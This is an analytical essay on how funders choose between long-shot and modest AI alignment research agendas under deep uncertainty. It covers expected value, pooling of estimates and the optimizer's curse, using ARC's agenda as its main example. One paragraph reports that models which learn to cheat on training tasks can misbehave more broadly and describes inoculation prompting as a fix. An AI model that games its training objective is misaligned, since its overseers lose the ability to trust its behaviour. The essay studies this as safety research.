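# Long shots and modest bets in AI alignment research: choosing when the chance of success is deeply uncertain

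## The choice between a long shot and a modest agenda

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. The main difficulty is that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. *Learning Theory*, a research programme of the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several ways a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely in another setting: the inputs shift, somebody writes a hostile prompt, the reward signal measures the wrong thing, or human oversight fails. Many researchers fear that such a failure in a very capable system could be catastrophic, even leading to a permanent loss of human control.

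Alignment researchers disagree about what to do and pursue different agendas, which are lines of research with their own aims and accounts of how they would reduce risk. Agendas compete for the same money and people. Some would remove much of the risk if they worked but probably will not work, while others will probably work but remove only a little. Anyone who funds this research or picks a career in it has to choose between them without knowing how likely the long shots are to work.

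### Success, payoff and expected risk reduction

A long shot is an agenda with a low chance of success and a large payoff if it succeeds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is pursuing one. It aims to find mathematical explanations of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour, and then to train AI systems against what those explanations predict. A modest agenda will probably succeed, but its payoff is small. One example is pragmatic interpretability, the approach described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), in which researchers apply partial knowledge of a model's internals to concrete safety problems and check their progress on proxy tasks.

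Calling an agenda a long shot or modest is not a criticism. Robert Wiblin (2025), introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time "should help us muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Wiblin openly presents this as a modest payoff.

On the other side is ARC, the long shot that Paul Christiano now leads. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gave it a roughly 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Counting smaller routes to impact as well, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent", for instance from 20% to 19.6%. That cut is 2% of the risk but only 0.4 points, where a point is one percentage point of the probability of an AI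 catastrophe. Points are more convenient because a funder can compare them across agendas without asking what each adviser took the total risk to be.

Three quantities describe an agenda. Its success probability, p, is the chance that it delivers its payoff in time to matter if fully funded. Its payoff is the number of points of risk it removes if it succeeds. Its expected risk reduction is the product of the two, which is the average number of points it would remove if it could be tried many times.

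### A worked example

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, and that a funder can fully fund one of two agendas. The modest agenda has an 80% chance of reducing the risk by 0.5 percentage points, so its expected risk reduction is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. The long shot would reduce the risk by 40 points, to 10%, if it worked, and by nothing if it failed. The advisers' estimates of its chance of success range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

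| Success probability of the long shot | Its expected risk reduction | Compared with the modest agenda's 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 points | a hundredth |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 points | a tenth |
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 points | equal |
| 1 in 10 | 4 points | ten times |

The break-even probability is the value of p at which the two agendas have equal expected risk reduction. Here 40 × p = 0.4, so p = 1%. The advisers' estimates fall on both sides of 1%. By the lowest estimate, the long shot is a hundred times worse than the modest agenda, and by the highest it is ten times better. The advisers who gave these two estimates may agree about everything except p.

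The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and by Christiano's figures the total risk of takeover is less than 40 points. The break-even probability also depends on the payoff. If the long shot removed 4 points instead of 40, p would have to reach 10% for the two agendas to be equally good, and the modest agenda would be better across nearly the whole range. The example holds the payoff fixed to isolate the problem with p.

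Unless a variation on the example changes this, returns are proportional to funding, so half the budget buys half of an agenda's expected risk reduction. If the funder gives a share s of the budget to the long shot and the rest to the modest agenda, the total is 40ps + 0.4(1 − s) points. For any fixed p this is a straight line in s, so the best share is everything or nothing, except when p is exactly 1% and every split does equally well. A funder who wants to split the money therefore needs a reason beyond expected risk reduction.

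### Deep uncertainty

An insurer does not know which houses will burn this year but knows roughly how many will. A funder who faces the long shot has no comparable estimate and must decide under deep uncertainty, where the evidence does not single out one probability, or even a full list of outcomes. The term comes from operations research and engineering. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of such decisions, quotes an encyclopedia definition in which either people can list several plausible alternatives but cannot rank them by likelihood, or "what is known is only that we do not know." *Deep Uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) adds a sign that is easier to observe, which is that experts cannot agree on the probabilities.

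Luce and Raiffa's 1957 classification had three categories: certainty, risk (each outcome has a known probability) and uncertainty (the probabilities are unknown or meaningless). In *Defining Uncertainty* (2003), Walker, Harremoës and colleagues replaced these categories with a scale that descends through four levels from complete knowledge, which nobody attains.

Statistical uncertainty is the mildest level, where statistics describe the unknown adequately, as they do with measurement error. A funder would be at this level if a thousand earlier agendas had resembled the long shot and a dozen of them had worked. The next level is scenario uncertainty, where people can describe a range of outcomes but don't understand the mechanisms behind them well enough to give any one outcome a probability. For example, a funder could describe a future in which ARC's methods scale to the largest models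 and another in which they stall on toy networks, but would struggle to say how much likelier one is than the other.

In recognized ignorance, people know neither the functional relationships nor the statistical properties of what they are studying, and even the basis for writing scenarios is weak. Walker and colleagues split this level into ignorance that research can reduce and ignorance that it cannot. Some of the ignorance about ARC looks reducible, since Christiano sees a significant probability that, if its technical bet fails, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. At the bottom is total uncertainty, where people do not know what they do not know. (The label is Mogensen and Thorstad's; Walker and colleagues call it total ignorance.)

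The level of uncertainty affects what kind of plan makes sense. Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison between two voyages. Captain Cook knew enough about the globe to chart a course years ahead. Lewis and Clark had no maps of the western United States. They knew they would come to forks in the route but not where or when, so they needed a plan that would work despite surprises or that they could change in response.

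Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level to the scale, between statistical and scenario uncertainty, for imprecise probabilities. An imprecise probability is a set of probabilities used in place of a single one. The textbook example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is 1/3, but the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone with imprecise probabilities keeps that whole interval instead of choosing one value from it.

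One can picture such a person's opinion as a committee in which each member holds one precise probability that the evidence permits. For the long shot, the members' values of p run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, so its expected risk reduction ranges from 0.004 to 4 points. The modest agenda's 0.4 points lie inside that range. Members who put p above 1% favour the long shot, and those who put it below favour the modest agenda. If the committee prefers an option only when every member does, it has no preference here, and the funder needs another way to decide. The range of p does not include how likely each value is. A person who gives each value a weight and averages them is back to one number, and over a range this wide the highest estimates largely determine it.

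Unawareness is a different problem, in which the decision-maker has failed to conceive of a state of the world, action or outcome that bears on the choice. Even a very wide range for p concerns a proposition that somebody has written down. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, gave a mild example of unawareness in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). Matolcsi thought the ambitious plan hopeless but saw a decent chance that the work would produce some neat empirical technique, much as earlier interpretability research had produced sparse autoencoders (a tool for picking out the concepts a network uses). One can foresee such a by-product in general terms but cannot list it with a payoff. The surprise could also be unwelcome, since a method that explains how networks work might help developers build more capable ones.

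### Why alignment agendas fall under it

The worked example is at the level of imprecise probabilities because its payoffs are known, its list of outcomes is complete, and only p is in dispute. Real agendas are at a lower level, where less is known.

Nobody has yet aligned a broadly superhuman AI, by ARC's method or any other, so there is no class of similar cases from which to calculate a base rate. Christiano argued instead by analogy with mathematics and physics, where people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably managed to explain them by hand. Developers now use gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a network's weights, to find far more complex patterns in neural networks, and ARC hopes to find the explanations the same way. Christiano called this a bold hypothesis and gave it less than even odds. Matolcsi drew a gloomier lesson from mathematics.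 He pointed out that people have used informal plausibility arguments there for a very long time, but no one has produced a formal language for them, which ARC's plan as he knew it would eventually have needed. He also mentioned the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about grids of plus and minus ones that mathematicians overwhelmingly expected to be true, and for which ARC's staff had found no simple explanation. Both men know the agenda from the inside, but their examples from mathematics don't show how often projects like ARC's succeed.

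Estimates of the chance of success also depend on what counts as success. Christiano's 10% refers to finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending this to models trained on real-world data, and using the results for estimates of a stated quality. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, replied to Matolcsi that he thought the best case for the work rests on an intermediate goal, a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. ARC's goals have also changed. In 2025 its researchers expected to treat some of the facts inside a network as brute regularities that need no explanation. By 2026, Christiano reported, they had dropped this and aimed to explain everything in a purely computational system, which he thought made the agenda look a lot more ambitious and the rest of the path more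 plausible. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 may therefore differ partly because they refer to different goals.

Parts of the agenda are too vague for anyone to estimate their chance of success. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Michael Winer (2026) lists the ingredients it still needs. One, optional but attractive, is a tool that would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Winer wrote that nobody had turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it is hard to say what a probability of success would mean for a conjecture that no one has stated. Another ingredient is a specification of what the model should be aligned to. He considered this the most neglected part and thought ARC could not test techniques for it for years. The wider field has no agreed standard for judging agendas either. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025),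 a survey of the field, sorts agendas by the core problems they address, but describes its list as "noncanonical" and as belonging to one view of alignment.

The definition of p includes the phrase "in time to matter", which depends on a deadline that nobody knows. Scott Alexander (2026), in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The middle half of that forecast covers 18 years. If such AI is the deadline, an agenda that will produce results in 2034 has a 50% chance of being too late, which halves its probability of success however sound the idea is. Slowing AI development could postpone the deadline, but Christiano expected any such delay to gain months or years rather than decades.

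Finally, the systems to be aligned do not exist yet. ARC's plan, as Matolcsi described it, builds its explanation of a model while the model is in training. If developers stop training models from scratch and only refine old ones, ARC will have missed the part of training it needed to observe, and Matolcsi understood ARC to accept that this could be fatal to the plan. However, Christiano judged in 2026 that his 2016 description of future AI fitted that year's systems well, and he expected the remaining changes before superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller. If he is right, present models are decent stand-ins for future ones. Even so, he put a 20–30% chance on existing methods of alignment and control breaking down before superhuman AI, and thought that many of them would break down together. ARC's work is meant as a backup for that case, a dependence that the simple example leaves out by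 giving each agenda its own payoff.

Estimates of a long shot's chance of success can vary widely. Matolcsi reported that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. His own figure was "~0%". He explained that the stakes were so high that if he had chosen a larger number merely for fear of overconfidence, he would have had to conclude that he should go back to working there. A rounded zero is hard to use in a calculation, because 1 in 300 and 1 in 10,000 both round to 0%, yet with a payoff of 40 points they give expected risk reductions of about 0.13 and 0.004 points. Disagreement about the whole field is just as wide. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, attributes much of the variation in experts' estimates of AI risk to disagreement over whether alignment is a project on the scale of the Apollo programme or something far harder.

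Modest agendas are uncertain too, but the uncertainty is more about how much success would reduce risk than about whether they will succeed. For example, models that learn to cheat on their training tasks sometimes start to misbehave more widely, and inoculation prompting tries to prevent this with training prompts that present the cheating as acceptable in its context. In the experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models trained with such prompts had misalignment scores very close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. That result makes a high p believable, but it doesn't establish how much the technique would reduce catastrophe risk. The entry on inoculation prompting in the *Shallow Review* relies on many assumptions to get from the technique to safer advanced AI, including that alignment is a superficial feature of a model and that capabilities will grow smoothly. Experiments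 can therefore support a figure like the 80% in the worked example, but the 0.5 points are much closer to a guess.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that a rational person represents every uncertainty with probabilities. They argue that the funder has to do something with the money, even if that means leaving it in the bank, and that an observer can find a probability that fits whatever the funder does. Suppose the size of the modest agenda is varied until the funder cannot choose between it and the long shot. If that happens when the modest agenda is worth 0.2 expected points, then a funder who cares only about expected points is treating p as 0.5%, since 40 × 0.005 = 0.2. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage made this idea rigorous. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility under one probability function, where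 utility measures how much the person values each outcome. On this view, people who are deeply uncertain still have probabilities, and "deep uncertainty" describes how they feel about them.

The reply has some force even against people who think they have given up probabilities. In Robust Decision Making, analysts test plans against a large set of simulated futures. If they score each plan by the share of futures in which it does acceptably, that share behaves like a probability that gives every simulated future equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry about measures of robustness in general, but suggest that it may be answerable.

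But this reply doesn't help the funder choose. It guarantees only that some value of p will fit the choice once the funder has made it. Giving the money to the modest agenda fits any p below 1%, and giving it to the long shot fits any p above 1%. Christiano, at 10%, and Matolcsi, near zero, can both satisfy Savage's conditions.

Some people's choices also don't fit any single probability function. Many people who face Ellsberg's urn would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that black is less likely than red, and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single probability function can account for both. A Bayesian will answer that these people are making a mistake. Perhaps they are, but this answer changes the claim from one about what anyone who acts must already believe to one about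 which consistency conditions a rational person ought to accept. Defenders of imprecise probabilities reject some of those conditions.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A funder might reach p = 1% from a long record of similar projects, or by taking the midpoint between two advisers' figures. The expected risk reduction is 0.4 points either way, but one new result could raise the second estimate tenfold while barely changing the first. Unawareness is even harder to account for. The funder can assign a probability of 5%, say, to outcomes that nobody has thought of, but calculating an expected value also requires a payoff for those outcomes, and the funder has no basis for choosing one.

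A funder who settles on a probability still has to decide how to act on it. At p = 2%, the long shot's expected risk reduction is 0.8 points, twice that of the modest agenda, but there is a 98% chance that the money achieves nothing. Savage's theorem allows the funder to value a 40-point reduction 80 times as much as a half-point reduction, or only 30 times as much. With the second valuation, the modest agenda has the higher expected utility.

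## Why the highest estimates decide the expected value

In the worked example, the average estimate of p can favour the long shot even when most of the individual estimates favour the modest agenda, because a few large estimates raise the average. The ranking can then depend on how high the funder sets the top of the range for p, or on how the funder combines several advisers' estimates.

### Averaging over the range

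The advisers' estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, a range of three orders of magnitude. A funder with no reason to favour any part of that range might use a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability. The mean of a log-uniform distribution from a to b is (b − a) / ln(b/a), which here is 0.0999 / 6.91, or 1.45%. With a payoff of 40 points, the long shot has an expected value of 0.58 points, compared with 0.4 for the modest agenda.

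| Values of p | Probability | Mean p within this band | Contribution to the long shot's 0.58 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | one third | 0.039% | 0.005 |
| 0.1% to 1% | one third | 0.39% | 0.05 |
| 1% to 10% | one third | 3.9% | 0.52 |

The top order of magnitude, from 1% to 10%, supplies 90% of the mean. Values above 5% supply half of it, though they have only a tenth of the probability. Slices of equal width contribute equally because the density of a log-uniform distribution is proportional to 1/p, and calculating the mean multiplies that density by p, which cancels the 1/p. The slice from 5% to 10% is half the width of the whole range.

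Yet there is a two-thirds chance that p is below the break-even probability of 1%. At the median p of 0.32%, the long shot is worth only 0.13 points. A funder who backed the long shot and later learned the true value of p would probably find that the modest agenda had been the better choice.

Expected value still uses the mean. Suppose 3,000 unrelated agendas had success probabilities that followed this distribution. About 43 of them would succeed, and 39 of those would come from the thousand with p above 1%. If the funder can't tell the promising agendas from the hopeless ones, each has about a 43 in 3,000 chance of success, which is the mean of 1.45%.

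### Moving the ends of the range

The range is illustrative, so it matters how much the answer changes when its ends move.

| Range of p | Mean p | Long shot's expected risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 20% | 2.63% | 1.05 points |
| 0.01% to 10% | 1.45% | 0.58 points |
| 0.01% to 2% | 0.38% | 0.15 points |
| 0.001% to 10% | 1.09% | 0.43 points |
| 0.0001% to 10% | 0.87% | 0.35 points |

If the highest estimate falls from 10% to 2%, the long shot drops to 0.15 points and ranks below the modest bet. The two agendas tie when the highest estimate is about 6.5%. Few people could say whether their most optimistic estimate of an agenda's chances should be 6% or 10%, but the ranking depends on it. The high estimates also deserve extra suspicion because of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated.

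The bottom of the range matters less, but each order of magnitude the funder adds there takes some probability away from the top. Adding one leaves the long shot just ahead at 0.43 points, and adding a second puts it behind. A log-uniform distribution cannot reach zero, so the range has no natural lower bound, and Matolcsi's "~0%" does not supply one.

The funder also chooses the shape of the distribution. Spreading probability evenly over p itself, instead of over its orders of magnitude, would give a mean of 5% and an expected risk reduction of 2 points. Both distributions are common ways to represent ignorance about a quantity, but here their means differ by a factor of more than three.

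### Combining advisers' estimates

Advisers usually give single numbers instead of distributions. Suppose four of them put p at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is 2.8%, which makes the long shot worth 1.1 points. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the four estimates become 1:9, 1:99, 1:999 and 1:9,999. The fourth root of their product is about 1:307, or a probability of 0.32%, which makes the long shot worth 0.13 points. The long shot is nearly three times as good as the modest agenda by the arithmetic mean, but less than a third as good by the geometric mean.

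The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the most optimistic adviser's estimate. If that adviser lowers their estimate from 10% to 2%, the mean falls to 0.78% and the long shot loses to the modest bet. If instead the adviser who said 0.01% lowers their estimate to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by two thirds.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls averaging forecasts linear pooling and the geometric alternative logarithmic pooling. It says the main attraction of logarithmic pooling is that it gives due weight to low probabilities from experts. An expert who says 0.01% instead of 1% may know of a specific obstacle, but the arithmetic mean is nearly the same either way.

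A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the arithmetic mean. Suppose that one adviser has taken all the evidence into account and the others have nothing to add, but the funder doesn't know which adviser that is. If each is equally likely to be the one, p is 10% with probability 1/4, 1% with probability 1/4, and so on, so the overall chance of success is the arithmetic mean. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the same rule from an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and both readings are equally likely, its overall chance of being true is 55%.

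Another objection in the post is that the geometric mean can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, if exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%, the geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Logarithmic pooling rescales the results to total 100%, but then an event's probability depends on which other events the experts were asked about. A funder who asks about "success" and one who asks about three separate routes to success could get different total probabilities of success from the same advisers.

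Readers of the post replied with a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which makes a cheap ticket seem well worth buying. Another reader then gave a case with the same numbers that supports the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine work from the length of the sequence and answer 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and answers 1 in 10. A funder can't tell from the numbers alone which of these cases the long shot resembles.

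Forecasting records give the geometric approach some support. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula based on the logarithms of odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The formula beat several widely used methods. But 69 events provide little evidence about chances as small as a long shot's. Even if every event had a true probability of 2.8%, there would be a one in seven chance that none happened, so such a record could not reliably distinguish 2.8% from 0.32%.

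Forecasters can also do well by the usual measures without answering the funder's question. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two estimates, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. A test that only counts correct yes-or-no calls therefore can't distinguish between the two rules. For estimates of 10% and 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.33%. Both are well below 50%, but only the first is above the funder's 1% threshold, so the funder would choose a different agenda depending on the rule.

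Neither way of averaging is right when advisers have separate evidence. Suppose two advisers both start at 0.1%, the rate at which they think ambitious agendas succeed, and each then finds independent evidence that raises the estimate to 1%. Both averages are 1%, but each finding multiplies the odds by about ten, so together they raise the probability to about 9%. Tammet and colleagues give the general formula, which multiplies the two reported odds and divides by the starting odds. It works only if the advisers started from the same odds, and it counts evidence twice if they relied on the same facts.

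ARC's present and former staff have seen much of the same evidence and disagree about what it implies. Their estimates look more like competing views, one of which may be right, than like independent findings, so the arithmetic mean seems the better starting point for this kind of dispute. The geometric mean also requires more precision about small chances than people have. Pooling a 10% estimate with "~0%" gives 1.9% if "~0%" means 1 in 300, and 0.33% if it means 1 in 10,000. An estimate of exactly 0% makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other advisers think.

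Equal weights are harder to defend than averaging itself, but the result doesn't require them. The long shot has the higher expected value if the funder thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that the adviser who estimated a 10% chance of success is right, and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three advisers.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

We can also use a model of research to estimate p. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed one for problems whose difficulty nobody knows to within an order of magnitude. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* gives as examples nuclear fusion and writing down a concrete description of human values. In the model, a problem has a fixed difficulty D. Spending D resources solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing.

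When we know little about D, the total spending needed to solve the problem, no single order of magnitude is very likely to contain it. The model approximates this with a log-uniform distribution from x, the least that could plausibly solve the problem, to y, the most it could plausibly need. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then ln(z/x) / ln(y/x), so each doubling of spending between x and y adds the same chance of success. Returns diminish because each doubling costs twice as much as the last. This gives a funder a reason to divide a budget, but the worked example leaves it out.

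If people have already spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance that the next doubling of resources solves the problem is then ln 2 / ln(y/z), provided that the doubling stays within the upper limit y. This is about 10% for a problem that might need up to 1,000 times the resources spent so far. Raising that limit to a million times only halves the chance, to about 5%.

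Very low estimates of the chance of success are therefore hard to explain by ignorance about difficulty alone. Suppose full funding would double the total effort on the long shot. For that doubling to have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the range of possible difficulties would have to cover about 3,000 orders of magnitude. An adviser who gives such a low estimate must have another reason.

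One possible reason is that the agenda can't work at all. The model assumes that a solution exists, and Cotton-Barratt corrects for this by multiplying by the probability that it does. If the long shot has a 10% chance of being possible, and a doubling would then have a 10% chance of being enough, p is 1%, exactly break-even. If the chance that it is possible is 0.1%, p is 0.01%. Much of a thousandfold disagreement about p may therefore be about whether the approach can work, and the logarithm doesn't reduce that part of the disagreement.

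The doubling rule also fails when people know that success is a long way off. Cotton-Barratt's example is sending people to other stars, which no budget increase will achieve soon. A project may also combine a task of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable amount of routine work, and it can't be finished for less than the routine work costs. ARC may be in this position if some of the ingredients on Winer's list have to wait for others. The rule also fails if a slow, reliable method would solve the problem at a known cost, because the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that cost. Finally, the model measures resources, not time, but p requires the agenda to succeed before a deadline, which more money may not help it meet.

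In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt used the model to estimate the value of extra research. In its simplest form, the value of another dollar is the annual benefit of a solution times the probability of eventual success, divided by the product of current annual spending and ln(y/z). For fusion, he supposed an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, annual spending of $5 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its current level (y/z = 100). These rough figures give $22 of benefit per dollar. If total spending must reach 10,000 times its current level for the same 50% chance, the benefit falls to $11. If the multiple stays at 100 but the chance of success is 0.5%, it falls to 22 cents. A funder should therefore put more effort into asking whether an agenda could work than into estimating how hard it would be.

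Failed attempts are evidence on both questions, but they are hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models a researcher who can try many approaches to one problem. Some approaches can never work, and even a valid one produces a breakthrough slowly if the problem is hard. A failure may therefore mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard, which would slow every other valid approach too.

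Suppose that an approach has a 50% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. Any untried approach then has a 22.5% chance of success in its first year. After one approach has failed for a year, the chance for an untried one falls to 18.5%, because the problem is now more likely to be hard. The failure of one alignment agenda can therefore lower a reasonable estimate of p for another agenda that nobody has started. Uncertainty about difficulty can also make it worthwhile to return to an abandoned approach. In Wu's model, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and revisiting old ones, whereas a researcher who knew how hard the problem was would never go back.

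### Ranking agendas by scores

Many funders would rather ask experts to score research areas than ask them for probabilities. In *Expert Survey*, a project for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to score areas of AI reliability and security research. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about an area. The first, on importance, was that resolving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

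Following their stated rule, they then kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both scales. A long shot can hardly pass, because an honest expert who thinks an agenda has a 1% chance of success, and would show little progress until it succeeded, should disagree with the statement on tractability, however large the payoff.

Even without the cutoff, the scale would hide the long shot's advantage. In the worked example, its payoff is 80 times that of the modest agenda, but the highest rating for importance is only five times the lowest. Suppose the long shot scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, while the modest agenda scores 3 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives the modest agenda 15 and the long shot 5. An expert might well rate the long shot's tractability 1 whether p is 0.01% or 10%, so these scores would be the same at 10%, where the long shot's expected risk reduction is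 ten times the modest agenda's. Multiplying ratings approximates an expected value only if a rating of 4 stands for twice as much as a rating of 2, but degrees of agreement aren't proportional to importance or tractability.

The definition of severe harm narrows the range of payoffs further. It covers anything that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion, so a research area that would prevent a serious industrial accident can score as highly on importance as one that would prevent a permanent loss of human control.

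O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions may disadvantage long-term research and work that needs more than $10 million. That choice is reasonable for their purpose, which was to inform near-term funding decisions instead of "grand-challenge"-style bets. They also list separately some areas with high importance and lower tractability. One is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned, which averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability.

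The samples were small. The researchers invited 515 people, and 53 rated at least one of the 105 areas. Experts rated only areas they knew, so 29 areas received too few ratings to rank. Three people rated the importance of the top area, forecasting which capabilities will emerge as models grow, and all gave it the maximum score of 5. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped from first place to sixth.

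The published list of the 15 most promising areas also doesn't follow the researchers' own rule. It contains the 15 areas with the highest promise scores, even though two of them, safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and understanding how language models reason (3.5), average below the tractability cutoff of 4. Two other areas meet both cutoffs but are missing from the list.

Averaging the ratings also hides the disagreement that matters most for a long shot. Experts disagreed most about AI architectures whose safety people could verify mathematically. Twelve experts rated this area, and their tractability ratings had a variance of almost 3. The largest possible variance on the scale is a little over 4, so many of the ratings must have been near the extremes. By contrast, the variance was 0.2 for work on detecting models' hidden capabilities. In an expected-value calculation, the experts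 most hopeful about verifiable architectures could have decided the result, but in the survey the area averaged 3.33 for tractability and ranked 45th out of 76.

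## How success estimates come out too high

The highest estimates of p largely determine the long shot's expected value, so a funder needs to know how far to trust them. There are several reasons to think they are too high, one of which applies even when every adviser is honest and has no tendency to guess high.

### The optimizer's curse

People usually choose between options by estimating the value of each and taking the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose this way should expect disappointment, even if their estimates are right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so the top-ranked option's estimate is usually too high.

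Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With 20 options, the highest is about 1.9 on average.

Suppose that a funder reviews 20 long shots, each with a true p of 0.1% and a payoff of 40 points. The advisers' errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds of their estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.9 orders of magnitude too high, a factor of about 74. That agenda will appear to have a p of 7.4%, so the funder will expect about 3 points from it, but its true expected value is only 0.04, a tenth of what the modest agenda offers. The chance that at least one of the 20 estimates is above the break-even probability of 1% is 97%, compared with 16% for a single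 agenda picked at random.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that, with three options, it falls from 0.85 standard deviations of the error in that case to 0.54 when the true values of neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, and to 0.07 when they differ by three. The best option is ranked first 73% of the time with a difference of one standard deviation and 98% of the time with a difference of three. For the 20 long shots, one standard deviation is a factor of ten in p. The funder can therefore trust the ranking if their true chances differ by factors of a thousand, but if they differ by factors of two or three, the top-ranked long shot is there mostly by luck.

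### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by moving it towards what one would have expected before seeing it. Statisticians call the earlier expectation the prior, the adjusted result the posterior, and the adjustment shrinkage. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, urged donors to adjust estimates this way in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

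Karnofsky compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. He describes a beer-rating site that gets this result by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same method would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky complained that donors ranked charities by rough calculations as if these were true expected values. This gives a wild guess as much weight as a careful measurement, and it gives charities an incentive to announce ambitious programmes and disclose little about them. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked out the mathematics for the post. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance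 (the square of its standard deviation), so a rougher estimate counts for less.

As a result, a more extravagant claim can justify a lower estimate. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates an action's value at X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The posterior mean is X/(X² + 1), which is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.01 when X is 100. People often try to be cautious by saying that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be wrong, but this leaves a value of 0.0001X, which grows without limit as X grows. Karnofsky objected that such discounts may not properly reflect how weak the evidence is.

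*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues that this result depends on an extremely confident prior. Under a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. If the prior is instead normal in orders of magnitude, very large values are much more likely, and the mean is higher than the median.

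Suppose the funder's prior for ambitious agendas has a median p of 0.1% and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and an adviser's estimate of 10% has an error of the same size. The two count equally, so the posterior median is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, at 1%. The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√2, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, and its mean is about 3.6% (counting values above 1 as 1). Shrinkage therefore cuts the long shot's expected value from 4 points to 1.4, which is still more than three times the modest agenda's 0.4.

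That result depends on the two spreads:

| Spread of the prior | Error of the estimate | Posterior median | Posterior mean | Long shot's expected risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 1 order | 1% | 3.6% | 1.4 points |
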